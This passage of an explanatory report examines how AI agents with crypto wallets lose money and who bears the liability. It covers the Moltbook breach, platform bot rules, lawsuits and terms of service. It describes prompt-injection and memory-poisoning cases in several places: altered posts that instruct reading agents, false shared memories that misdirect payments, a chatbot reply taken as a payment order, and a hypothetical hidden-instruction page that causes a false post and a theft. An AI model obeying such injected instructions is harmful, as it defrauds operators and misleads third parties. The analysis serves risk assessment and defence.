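A security flaw in a platform can expose many agents at once. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026, especially among people interested in OpenClaw. Its founder said AI had built it and he had written none of the code. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes in *Hacking Moltbook* how its researchers found within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's main database.

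Moltbook's website contained a key for connecting to its database. Publishing this kind of key is normally safe because separate rules limit which records each visitor can see or edit. Moltbook hadn't set those rules, so the database exposed login credentials for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text.

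An attacker could have posted as any agent on Moltbook or edited other agents' posts. Editing posts was potentially worse than reading them, because thousands of agents used the site as a source of information. A single altered post could have carried an instruction to every agent that read it, including any with access to a wallet. Operators could limit what those agents spent, but they could not repair Moltbook's database.

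Moltbook's missing database rules left every agent on the platform open to impersonation. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer late on January 31, and the team closed the last known gap a little over three hours later. The team needed several attempts because its first fix protected private data but left public posts open to editing. Wiz doesn't report that anyone stole money, and Moltbook's credentials gave access to accounts on the site, not to wallets.

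The database also listed only about 17,000 human owners for its 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a simple program. Anyone investigating a malicious post would have had little reason to trust the name on it.

### Causes and missing controls

| Case | Cause | Missing control | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
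| Lobstar Wilde | A new session had no record of the earlier balance | Code to calculate the payment; a separate wallet for the free tokens | The operator |
| Grok and Bankr | Bankr accepted a chatbot's reply as a payment order | A block on orders from Grok; a default spending cap | Bankr |
| AIXBT | An intruder used the dashboard, according to its maintainer | Stronger access controls; a transfer cap | AIXBT's team |
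| Moltbook | Anyone could read and change the database | Access rules for the database | Moltbook |
| ElizaOS experiments | The agent relied on false records in a shared memory | Separate histories for each user; a recipient check outside the model | The framework's developers and the operator |

A cap that covered the right tokens would have limited all three losses of real money, though their causes were quite different. But it would not have fixed Moltbook's database, and an ElizaOS agent could still have kept sending small payments to the wrong person.

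### How common these losses are

These cases can show how agents lose money, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of losses and the number of agents with money in their wallets over the same period. The agent totals that launchpads publish include inactive agents, and operators have little reason to report small losses, such as $200.

The available records also depend on news coverage. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news reports, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* explains. The database's entry on Grok and Bankr draws on two published reports. Famous agents and funny mistakes are therefore more likely to enter the record than small thefts from little-known agents.

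Crypto security firms keep larger lists, but these aren't a reliable way to find losses involving AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported 207 crypto attacks in the six months to early August but did not say how many involved an agent. Halborn's roundup for May 2026 lists only hacks above $1 million, which excludes the Grok theft. SlowMist has cataloged 2,360 hacks, including much smaller ones, but sorts them by method, such as a stolen private key or a faulty smart contract. Searching its list for "AI" doesn't help much. One match is a $152,809 attack on a service called AlpsCon AI Trade Hub, which SlowMist attributes to contract flaws and a test account left on an approved list.

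Even counting the known cases requires some decisions. Attackers compromised 14 Bankr wallets later in May 2026, which could count as one incident or 14. The AIXBT case could count as a failure of the agent or an ordinary break-in. The OECD's entry on Lobstar Wilde gives a different explanation from that of the agent's creator, so a tally of causes based on that entry would probably include an error.

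The amounts are small by the standards of crypto crime. Lobstar Wilde, Grok and AIXBT together lost about $750,000 by the highest estimates, and much of that was paper value. Another project, 79th Vault, lost about $12.5 million through a single stolen key, according to SlowMist, though it later recovered most of the money. This comparison is a weak measure of the risk to any one agent, because other crypto services hold far more money than these agents do.

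The cases also cannot show how much protection a cap provides in practice, because they exclude uncapped wallets that never lost anything and attacks that a cap stopped.

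## How social platforms admit, label and remove bot accounts

Spending caps limit what an agent's operator can lose, but not what the agent publishes. The social platform controls that by deciding which software may post, what a bot's profile must disclose and when to remove an account. Platforms wrote most of these rules to fight spam, so the rules only partly cover agents that handle money.

### Three ways to post

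The official way for software to post on X is through X's application programming interface (API), a set of commands for outside developers. A developer registers an app and receives keys that identify the app in each request. Those keys are enough if the agent posts from the developer's own account.

A launchpad usually needs to post from its customers' accounts, so it uses a delegated login called OAuth. The operator signs in to X and approves the launchpad's app, and X issues a token that lets the app act for that account. The launchpad never sees the password, and the operator can cancel the token at any time.

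Browser automation avoids the API. Software opens the X website, signs in with the operator's password or a saved login, then clicks and types as a person would.

| Route | What X can see | What X can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | The app, the account and each request | The app or the account |
| Delegated login | The launchpad's app and every account it posts from | One account, or the app and every agent that posts through it |
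| Browser automation | What looks like a person's login, apart from any odd timing or behavior | The account or the login session |

If a launchpad's agents use a delegated login, X can stop all of them from posting by suspending one app. The launchpad could spread that risk by making each operator register a separate app, but under X's *Restricted use cases*, X can then take action against both the launchpad and its customers. Browser automation doesn't require an app that X could suspend, but X warns that it may permanently suspend accounts that use it.

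X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API* describes another, more tightly controlled kind of bot account. The account has no password, and the developer can operate it only with a single, revocable token. X labels it "Automated by" followed by the owner's handle. The token's permissions cover private messages and reading posts, but not publishing posts, so an agent that needs to post publicly still has to use an ordinary account.

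### What X requires of bots

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make account holders responsible for whatever an app does with their account. An operator who approves a launchpad's app is therefore responsible to X for the agent's posts, even though the launchpad wrote the software. The launchpad must also explain what the agent will do, get the operator's express consent and stop when the operator asks. It can't treat a delegated login as consent to automated posting.

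X's *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account that uses the API to carry an "Automated" label, state in its bio that it is a bot and who runs it, and link to an account that a person manages. The sample wording names the operator by an X handle or a company name. This gives readers someone to contact, but a handle can be a pseudonym, so finding the person behind it would take a separate identity check. The label may not be universal, since X still describes it on a help page as "currently in testing".

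X is stricter about replies and requires an AI bot to get written approval before it replies to people. The bot may reply only to people who have invited contact, for example by mentioning it, and only once per interaction. In February 2026 X began enforcing part of this through its API. Automated replies now fail unless the original poster has mentioned or quoted the account, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026). A technical block works better than a written rule because X doesn't have to catch each offender, but this one doesn't stop software that posts through the website.

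These rules would not have protected Grok's wallet. X requires that a bot be invited to reply, and Grok's reply invited Bankr's bot by tagging it. The reply rules cover whether someone wants to hear from a bot, but not whether a post should be able to move money. The guidelines do require developers of services that send crypto tips at a user's request to comply with financial regulations.

X forbids posting substantially similar content across several accounts and using many accounts for the same purpose, which is a particular problem for launchpads. If a launchpad gives thousands of customers the same template for promoting a token, their agents could look like a spam network even though each customer runs only one agent.

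X can hide an account's posts from search, suspend the account or end a developer's API access. It can also audit a developer once a year.

### Discord, Telegram and Bluesky

Discord, a chat service, makes bots a separate type of account and marks them with a tag beside their names. It forbids developers from automating ordinary user accounts and can terminate accounts that are automated anyway. Each bot belongs to a developer or a team. Discord must verify a bot, including the owner's identity, before the bot can join more than 100 servers (Discord's term for communities). Discord therefore knows who is responsible for the most widely used bots, but the people who use those bots may not.

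Telegram registers bots through an official bot called BotFather. Their usernames normally end in "bot", and the bots can't message people who haven't contacted them first. Telegram links each bot to the account that created it but doesn't show that account to the bot's users. Bluesky's developer guidance, much like X's rule, allows bots to reply to people, or to like and repost their posts, only if those people have tagged the bot.

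X requires more public disclosure about who runs a bot than Discord or Telegram does, but it relies more on operators to disclose this themselves.

### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an account where all or nearly all of the posts or actions are not the work of a person. Operators can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law places this duty on whoever uses the bot and imposes none on the platform.

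An agent that hides that it is a bot while urging people to buy its token comes closest to a violation. But enforcers would still have to prove that the operator meant to deceive buyers, which is difficult if the operator wrote one line of instructions and let the agent run unsupervised. A court would also have to accept that selling a token counts as a commercial transaction in goods or services.

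Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't depend on intent. It has applied since August 2, 2026, and two of its duties matter most for agents:

- **Providers**, the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name, must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- **Deployers**, those who use an AI system professionally, must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

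Both duties were in force in December 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, with a short grace period for older systems.

Under the EU AI Act, a launchpad that sells agents under its own brand looks like a provider, and a business that runs an agent looks like a deployer. Hobbyists aren't deployers, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Deployers don't have to disclose AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but this exemption will rarely cover an agent that posts without approval. Neither California nor the EU requires a bot to name its operator, so X's rules go further on that point.

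### Eliza Labs and the price of access

A platform that controls access can also charge for it. Eliza Labs, whose ElizaOS agents relied on X to reach the public, filed an antitrust lawsuit against X in 2025. The complaint, quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), alleges that X pressed the company to buy an enterprise license for $50,000 a month. Eliza, which already paid X more than $20,000 a year according to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*, declined the license.

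In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs and its founder, Shaw Walters. It suspended dozens of other crypto accounts at about the same time, including that of Pump.fun, a launchpad for joke tokens. The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s* found no official explanation, though some people in the industry suspected violations of X's API rules. Eliza Labs believed that X wanted to remove a competitor in AI agents. That may be true, but it doesn't easily explain why X also suspended crypto trading tools.

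The two companies kept talking over the summer. Walters said X asked for technical documentation in return for restoring the accounts, then stopped responding, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X*. In July xAI released Ani, an AI companion, and Eliza alleged that X had used the talks to extract Eliza's knowledge of how to build agents.

Eliza sued X in federal court in San Francisco on August 27, 2025. It accused X of holding a monopoly over "short form public posting" and argued that Bluesky and Meta's Threads were too small to compete (Agraz, 2025, *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*). Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over content moderation, so Eliza argued that the suspensions were business decisions aimed at a rival. It wanted its accounts back and triple damages.

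In October 2025 a California judge transferred Eliza Labs' antitrust suit against X to Texas because X's terms of service specify where users can sue, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). By the end of December the two sides had agreed to drop all claims, MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reported, and the Texas court had then dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice on Eliza's motion, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025).

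"With prejudice" means that Eliza can't bring the same claims again. The dismissal doesn't establish whether X acted lawfully or did what Eliza alleged. The companies may have settled, or Eliza may have decided the case wasn't worth the expense. Whether Section 230 protects a platform that suspends a competitor's agents remains an open question. The transfer to Texas may be a more useful precedent for other launchpads than the dismissal, since it shows that accepting X's terms can determine where they have to sue.

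### Whether a user's permission is enough

Eliza wanted access for its own business, whereas a shopping agent uses an account that already belongs to its user. The agent's developer can therefore argue that the user's permission is enough. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have disputed this since November 2025.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorize this, and Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

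Amazon won an early ruling against Perplexity on March 9, 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney barred the company from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about Power Ventures, a company that Facebook had told to stay off its site. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from its users. The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order about a week after she issued it, according to Weld's *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* (2026).

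On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges reasoned that the assistant was a tool, not a person. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers, so the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals.

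Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the district court.

Perplexity's victory is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether a user's permission can override a platform's refusal, because they found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon. They left open claims outside the CFAA and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to stop blocking agents by technical means.

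In an earlier case, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA but later succeeded with a contract claim. A court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

How the ruling applies to launchpads depends largely on where the agent runs. An OpenClaw agent that works through a browser on its operator's own computer resembles Comet. A hosted launchpad's servers usually contact X or another site directly, and the Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether that counts as access by the launchpad company. So businesses that run agents for people without programming skills can take the least reassurance from the ruling.

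Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, thinks where the software runs is a poor test, especially as AI companies move agents onto their own servers. He would ask whose task the agent is carrying out. If it is the user's, the agent's provider should share the user's right to enter, unless the platform can show that the provider used the visit for its own purposes. That test would be harder to apply to a launchpad than to Perplexity, because when an agent promotes a token and the launchpad takes part of each trading fee, the same post serves both the user and the launchpad.

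### The platform's veto and the user's right to delegate

The law may take years to settle who can admit an agent. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should have that power. They define a delegation right as account holders' authority to have software use privileges they already have. Account holders can revoke this authority, and the agent acts as their representative within the limits of the account.

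The case for letting platforms veto agents is that automation can harm people who never agreed to it. Agents can overload a service, weaken the signals it uses to detect fraud and expose other users' data. Neither the agent's user nor its developer bears all of the resulting harm.

The case against letting platforms veto agents is that they can use the veto to protect their own business. Perplexity argued that Amazon sued to suppress Comet, a product that undermined Amazon's advertising. Wu points out that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other retailers' sites. He also notes that Amazon could have closed the accounts of customers who used Comet, but that nothing in the record suggests it did.

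Zhang and Xu add that a platform's power to block agents can create what economists call a hold-up problem. Once users and developers have spent money adapting an agent to a platform, the platform can threaten to block it unless they pay. If they expect this, they may never build the agent.

Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join the deal. In a simplified version, the agent creates total value S if everyone cooperates, and the user and developer can secure v without the platform's cooperation. If no other partial group can produce anything, then:

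platform's share = (S − v) / 3

Suppose S is $100 and the agent costs the user and developer $80 to set up. If the platform can block it completely, v is zero and the platform takes about $33. The user and developer receive $67, less than they spent, so they don't build it. If a legal right to delegate guarantees them $70 without the platform's cooperation, the platform's share falls to $10 and they receive $90, which is $10 more than they spent. These figures are invented, but Eliza's complaint describes the same situation, in which X demanded $600,000 a year from a company that had already built its agents around X.

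An unconditional right to delegate would solve this problem at the expense of safety, because developers would have too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, which divides the responsibility:

- The user authorizes the agent and can withdraw that authority.
- The developer proves that the agent meets standards for security, record-keeping, data use and the rate of its requests.
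- The platform must admit a certified agent but can refuse one that is uncertified or breaks the rules.

In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification wastes less value than giving either side full control. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from a real dispute, so the simulations can't show how large the benefit would be. The benefit would also depend on whether certifiers could reliably tell safe agents from unsafe ones.

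The argument fits shopping better than posting. Someone who sends an agent to Amazon uses an existing account to buy something they could have bought themselves. Many launchpad agents have their own names and accounts and speak to strangers who never chose to deal with them, so they aren't clearly anyone's representative in Zhang and Xu's sense. Zhang and Xu also accept that platform control is more attractive where harm to third parties is the main concern, which is often true of an agent that promotes a token. A platform's veto over public posts is therefore easier to defend than one over purchases.

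X already requires AI reply bots to get its approval, which is something like certification. But X both sets the standard and judges the applicants, and it shares an owner with Grok, which competes with some of them. An independent certifier wouldn't have that conflict of interest, though someone would have to pay for it and keep its tests current as agents change.

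## What the terms of service make users accept

Operators have to follow X's bot rules because those rules are part of the contract for the account. The launchpad, the wallet company and the model provider have contracts too, and each company's contract sets out who pays when an agent causes a loss, which is usually the operator.

### Who answers for the agent

Cobo, which runs crypto wallets for AI agents, holds users responsible for everything their agents do, including things the users neither expected nor intended (Cobo, 2026). Metaplex's *AI Experience Terms of Use* (2026) cover Nori, an AI assistant for creating and selling tokens on the Solana blockchain. ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for AI Agent Actions* (2026) reproduces MetaMask's clause for users who give an agent their login credentials.

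Companies that supply the models take a similar approach. The last column shows Anthropic's consumer terms, which *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) and *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) both analyze.

| | Cobo | Metaplex | MetaMask | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 20, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | May 5, 2026 | October 8, 2025 |
| Who answers for the agent's acts | The user; each act is "deemed to be your own action" | The user; actions are "deemed authorized by you" | The user, who is "fully responsible" | The user, "solely at your own risk" |
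| Banned uses | Money laundering, sanctions evasion, market manipulation | Illegal use, deception, unlawful securities | Anything its acceptable use policy forbids | Illegal or harmful content, jailbreaking |
| Monitoring | May analyze transactions; does not review the agent's decisions | May monitor use, but has no duty to | The user must monitor the agent | Automated filters and some human review |
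| Power to suspend | At any time, without notice | For prohibited activity | — | For violations; may also degrade the service |
| Liability cap | Fees the user paid in the past 12 months | $100 | — | The amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| Indemnity (who covers the company's losses) | The user, unless Cobo was grossly negligent or dishonest | The user, with no stated exception | The user, possibly including breaches by the agent | The user is liable for outsiders' complaints about inputs and outputs |

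The dashes don't mean that MetaMask lacks such clauses. Virtuals and Bankr aren't in the table, and their terms may divide responsibility differently.

Cobo and Metaplex both reserve the right to monitor what users do but accept no duty to do so. Cobo's position is odder because it calls its infrastructure "a passive conduit" for the agent's instructions, even though its software checks every transaction against the user's limits before Cobo adds its share of the signature.

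Cobo also accepts very little responsibility for those checks. It lists two kinds of loss it will pay for, those caused by its failure, through gross negligence or worse, to sign a transaction that passed the checks, and those caused by its own deliberate, unauthorized action. The list doesn't include losses from signing a payment that the checks should have stopped. An operator who sets a $500 limit and loses $5,000 because of a bug may therefore have no claim under the contract, unless the law overrides it. Even a valid claim is capped at a year's fees, so an operator who paid no fees could recover nothing.

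Metaplex's terms contradict themselves. In one passage, Metaplex says that its AI service never starts or completes a blockchain transaction for users, who must approve each one themselves. In another, it says that the service may act on a user's behalf and that every action from the account counts as authorized. The second passage matters mainly when a transaction goes through without the user's approval.

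Small differences in wording can change how much a user can recover. Someone who had paid each company $10 in the past year could recover at most $10 from Cobo but up to $100 from Anthropic, whose cap never falls below $100.

### Terms written for human users

Many services that agents use have not adapted their terms to agents at all. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm's guide published in June, reviews the terms for the main websites and apps of seven leading protocols in decentralized finance (DeFi), where smart contracts handle trading and lending. It found that:

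- one of the seven defined "AI agent" and tried to make a person or company responsible for it;
- at least five restricted bots or other automated access, some with exceptions for approved connections;
- one let users share private keys with "agents or subcontractors" in limited cases, at the user's risk, while the rest banned sharing credentials;
- all seven made users promise that they weren't under sanctions or in a comprehensively sanctioned country;
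- at least six reserved the right to suspend access.

Cahill calls the survey informal and doesn't name the seven services, so the survey can't show how common these terms are across the industry. It is more useful for showing how old clauses fail when applied to agents. One major service makes users agree that all trades are "solely initiated by you". An agent that accepts this and then picks its own trades may have made a false statement in the operator's name. The sanctions promise is also hard to apply, because the operator, the agent's server and the holder of the signing key may all be in different countries, and it isn't clear whose location counts.

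The academic studies found a more consistent pattern among AI companies. Pandit and colleagues examined 21 documents that governed six services in November 2025: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. Two people separately annotated each service's terms using a list of 59 questions, then resolved their differences with an adjudicator. All six companies made users liable for what the model produced and accepted none of that liability themselves. None promised that the service would be accurate or stable, and none explained how users could control the outputs they were liable for.

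For Treude's study, two researchers read 14 documents from nine AI coding tools in early 2026. The companies generally gave users whatever rights they had in the generated code and made users responsible for checking that it was correct and legal. They differed more on who pays for lawsuits. Replit and Cursor required users to cover claims against the company, whereas OpenAI offered some business customers protection against claims over the model's output.

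Neither study examined an agent with a wallet or could show how often companies enforce their terms. Treude points out that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own action, however much the agent decided for itself. This assumption matters even more for launchpads. It is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but harder to justify when the launchpad advertised the agent as able to run unattended.

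### How the contracts stack up on one agent

Consider an agent built from four services: a launchpad with Metaplex's terms, a wallet with Cobo's, a model with Anthropic's and an account on X. The agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions. It announces on X that a major exchange will list its token, which is false, and sends $5,000 to the attacker. When the operator asks the companies to pay, each has an answer:

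- **The launchpad** treats the transfer as authorized because it came from the operator's account, and limits its liability to $100.
- **The wallet company** excludes losses from prompt injection if the payment was within the limits the operator had approved. Its cap is a year's fees, say $60.
- **The model provider** supplied the model at the user's own risk. Its cap is the amount the operator paid, say $240.
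- **X** holds the account owner responsible for whatever an app posts.

Even if the first three companies each paid the maximum, the operator would recover $400, or 8% of the loss. But the operator would probably get nothing, because a cap only limits what a company owes if a claim against it succeeds.

The operator could also end up paying the companies. Suppose a follower buys the token because of the false post, sues the launchpad and wins $20,000. Under an indemnity like Metaplex's, the launchpad could demand the $20,000 from the operator, plus its legal fees. The indemnity has no limit, even though the launchpad's own liability to the operator is capped at $100.

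However, an indemnity is worth only as much as the operator can pay. It may also be hard to collect, since Metaplex identifies its users by wallet address and doesn't issue usernames. A launchpad that relies on indemnities from anonymous customers may therefore bear more of the risk than its terms suggest.

Operators don't always sign all these contracts themselves. Those who bring their own API key have an account with the model provider. If a hosted launchpad supplies the model, the launchpad normally holds that account, and the operator bears the loss under the launchpad's terms instead of the provider's. Cahill describes a similar split among companies that relay transactions to a blockchain, whose terms sometimes bind only an app's developer and not its users.

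Bankr's wallets, which Privy runs, are layered in this way. Privy's *Developer terms of service* make the developer and its users "solely responsible" for protecting the string of characters used to recover a wallet. But people who control a wallet through posts on X never see that string, so they can do little to protect it. The terms leave Bankr and its customers to divide the risk between them.

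A breach of one contract can also cause a loss under another. Cahill warns that agents often evade bot detection, which may violate a site's terms. If the site then suspends the agent mid-trade, the operator may be unable to close the position before its value falls. The suspension would be legitimate, and the operator would have little basis to ask the wallet company or the model provider to cover the loss.

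### Whether an agent can accept terms

An operator who clicks "I agree" when signing up for a launchpad has made an ordinary contract. The legal effect is less clear when an agent encounters new terms while it works. For instance, a Virtuals agent that reads its own login codes could complete many registration forms without its operator knowing.

The agent can't become a party to the contract, because software isn't a legal person. Cobo states this and doesn't let agents open accounts in their own names. Two US laws address whether the agent's click binds the person who deployed it.

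The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that every state has adopted except New York, which has its own statute. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to a record without a person reviewing it. Such a program can make a contract with a person or with another electronic agent. The contract can be valid even if nobody knew what the program was doing.

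Similarly, under the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether the action is attributable to the operator depends on other law.

Neither law treats software as an agent in the older legal sense. A human agent, such as a broker, agrees to work for someone, owes that person loyalty and has limited authority. If a broker exceeds that authority, the client can sometimes escape the deal. UETA's drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool its user acts through. Cahill therefore warns operators not to assume that they can avoid a contract by showing that the software ignored its instructions.

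These laws fit a program that orders more printer paper when stock runs low. The owner chose the product, the supplier and the trigger, so it makes sense to treat the order as the owner's. But an operator who tells a language model to earn a 5% return in lending markets hasn't chosen the services the agent will use or the terms it will accept. The agent might even create other agents to do part of the work. Cahill knew of no court that had directly applied either statute to an AI agent of this kind.

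There are good arguments for binding the operator anyway. The operator chose to use the software and expects to benefit from it, and the other party cannot know what instructions the software was given. Courts have attributed the acts of automated systems to the people who deploy them, in cases that Cahill traces back to 1972.

The main argument against binding the operator is that the other party may have had no dealings with the operator. Under ordinary agency law, an agent's unauthorized acts can bind a person who gave the other side reason to believe the agent had authority. An agent that arrives with only a wallet address gives the other side little reason to believe anything about the person behind it. Courts will probably still start with the operator, since software can't pay damages, but they may hesitate when the terms are surprising or the operator is a consumer.

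The theft from Grok's wallet shows how hard it can be to attribute an AI agent's actions to a person or company. If Grok's reply to the attacker was legally xAI's act, xAI ordered Bankr to give the tokens away. If it wasn't, it is unclear who, if anyone, accepted terms for the wallet, since Bankr said nobody at xAI administered it.

Even when an agent can bind its operator, the company has to prove that the agent accepted the terms. Cahill points out that an agent working through a browser may dismiss a pop-up without recording its text, and that one using an API may never receive the terms. Talus, whose platform runs agents on a blockchain, uses its *Terms and conditions* to tell people who disagree with them not to use the service, but an agent can start using such a service without loading the page that contains the warning.

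Bankr asks for clearer consent when an agent sets up an account. According to Agent Skills' *Bankr*, a copy of the setup instructions, the agent must show the user a link to the terms and wait for explicit agreement. New users can't log in unless the agent adds "--accept-terms" to the login command. The flag is better evidence of consent than silence, but an agent could add it without asking the user.

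An agent can avoid a website's terms by sending transactions straight to the smart contract behind it. This used to take considerable skill, so mostly large trading firms did it, but Cahill says AI agents now let almost anyone do it. The operator then normally has no contract with the website's owner, although the wallet provider's terms may still apply. The operator also doesn't see the website's warnings and confirmation screens.

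### How well terms control agents

The most useful power that terms of service give a company is the ability to act quickly. Cobo can suspend an account without notice over a single suspicious transaction, or because it thinks its reputation is at risk. By contrast, Amazon took about four months to get a court order against Perplexity's shopping assistant.

Suspending an account doesn't always stop the spending. Cobo lets users export a complete private key without its help, even after it has closed their account. This protects customers from losing their savings in a dispute with the company. But anyone with the exported key can spend without Cobo's signature or limits, so closing a reckless operator's account could leave them with the same money and fewer controls. A company can also struggle to tell the operator about a suspension if it has only the agent's API key or wallet address.

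How well a ban on harmful conduct works depends on the company's efforts to find violations. Cobo prohibits market manipulation, and Metaplex prohibits using its AI to deceive people or create unlawful securities, but neither promises to look for violations. Launchpads that take a share of trading fees also have a financial reason not to examine closely what is driving the trades. The clearest benefit of a ban may come after someone complains, when the company can cite the clause and close the account.

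People harmed by a manipulative agent usually can't enforce a platform's ban on manipulation. Cobo's terms, for example, give no rights to outsiders except Cobo's corporate group and anyone who takes over the contract, so someone who loses money to a Cobo user's manipulative agent can't sue for breach of the ban. But outsiders never agreed to the liability cap or to arbitration, so neither should limit their claims for negligence or a defective product.

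Consumer law may protect operators more than the terms themselves do. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Pandit and colleagues argue that AI companies' terms may fail this test because they make users liable for outputs that the companies can fully control but users can't. The argument is at least as strong for a wallet that an agent can empty. But the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so someone who runs an agent as a business may not qualify.

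Companies already acknowledge these limits in general language. In July 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change to MetaMask's terms confirming that consumers in the UK and the European Economic Area keep their legal rights even if the terms conflict with them. The change gave those consumers no new protection. Most of the AI companies that Pandit and colleagues studied limit their liability "to the extent permitted by law", or similar wording, and leave users to find out what the law permits.

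Enforcing those rights can cost more than the loss. Cobo requires users to bring disputes individually, through arbitration in Hong Kong. Few people would do that over $300, even with a good case. Terms can also restrict what users report to regulators. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it.

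Companies could instead use their terms to encourage safer behavior. According to Treude, OpenAI's protection for business customers doesn't apply if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A launchpad could similarly cover part of an operator's loss if the operator had kept a spending cap and a recipient allowlist on. MetaMask's cover for transactions that pass its scanner already works somewhat like this.

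## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Terms of service settle only part of the question of who pays when an agent causes harm. Three invented cases, each with a loss of $10,000, show how much depends on who was harmed:

- **The operator:** An agent reads an invoice containing hidden instructions and sends $10,000 from its operator's wallet to a thief.
- **The outsider:** An agent posts that a freelance programmer hides malware in her clients' software. The accusation is false, and it costs her a $10,000 contract.
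- **The token buyer:** Someone spends $10,000 on an agent's token because its creators say the AI picks its own investments. In fact people pick them, and the token becomes almost worthless.

| | Operator | Programmer | Token buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest claim | Negligence, or a refund under payment law | Defamation | Misrepresentation |
| Likeliest defendant | The launchpad, wallet company or bank | The agent's operator, then the launchpad | The token's creators |
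| What the victim must show | A reasonable safeguard would have stopped the payment | The post was false and the defendant was at fault | The creators' claims were false and the buyer relied on them |
| Main obstacle | Disclaimers, and limits on claims for financial loss | Finding the operator | Whether the creators have any money left |

### Why agency law fits software badly

The agent did something harmful in at least two of these cases, but nobody can collect damages from it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which concludes that courts have to attribute the transaction to a user, a developer, a platform or someone else who can pay.

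Agency law already determines who is liable when human workers cause harm. An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually doesn't, because the contractor decides how to do the work. An employer can also escape liability if an employee abandons the job for a personal purpose, which lawyers call a frolic.

These rules work because the victim can still sue the contractor or the employee. If a court treated an AI agent as an independent contractor and held no one else liable, the victim would have nobody to sue. So the court has to find another defendant, and agency law has no rule for which company in the chain it should be.

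California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously. But *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that the law doesn't settle how to divide a loss between the user and the developer.

Most victims will therefore have to show that a particular person or company was careless. A negligence claim requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so, and harm that the failure foreseeably caused. Foreseeability is difficult to show with language models, since neither the developer nor the operator can predict a particular output. Some scholars argue that the general type of failure is foreseeable even when the details aren't. That argument is convincing for prompt injection, which launchpads warn about in their own documentation.

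### The operator's emptied wallet

The thief owes the operator $10,000, but the operator may never find out who the thief is. The operator might instead be able to recover the money from the company that processed the payment.

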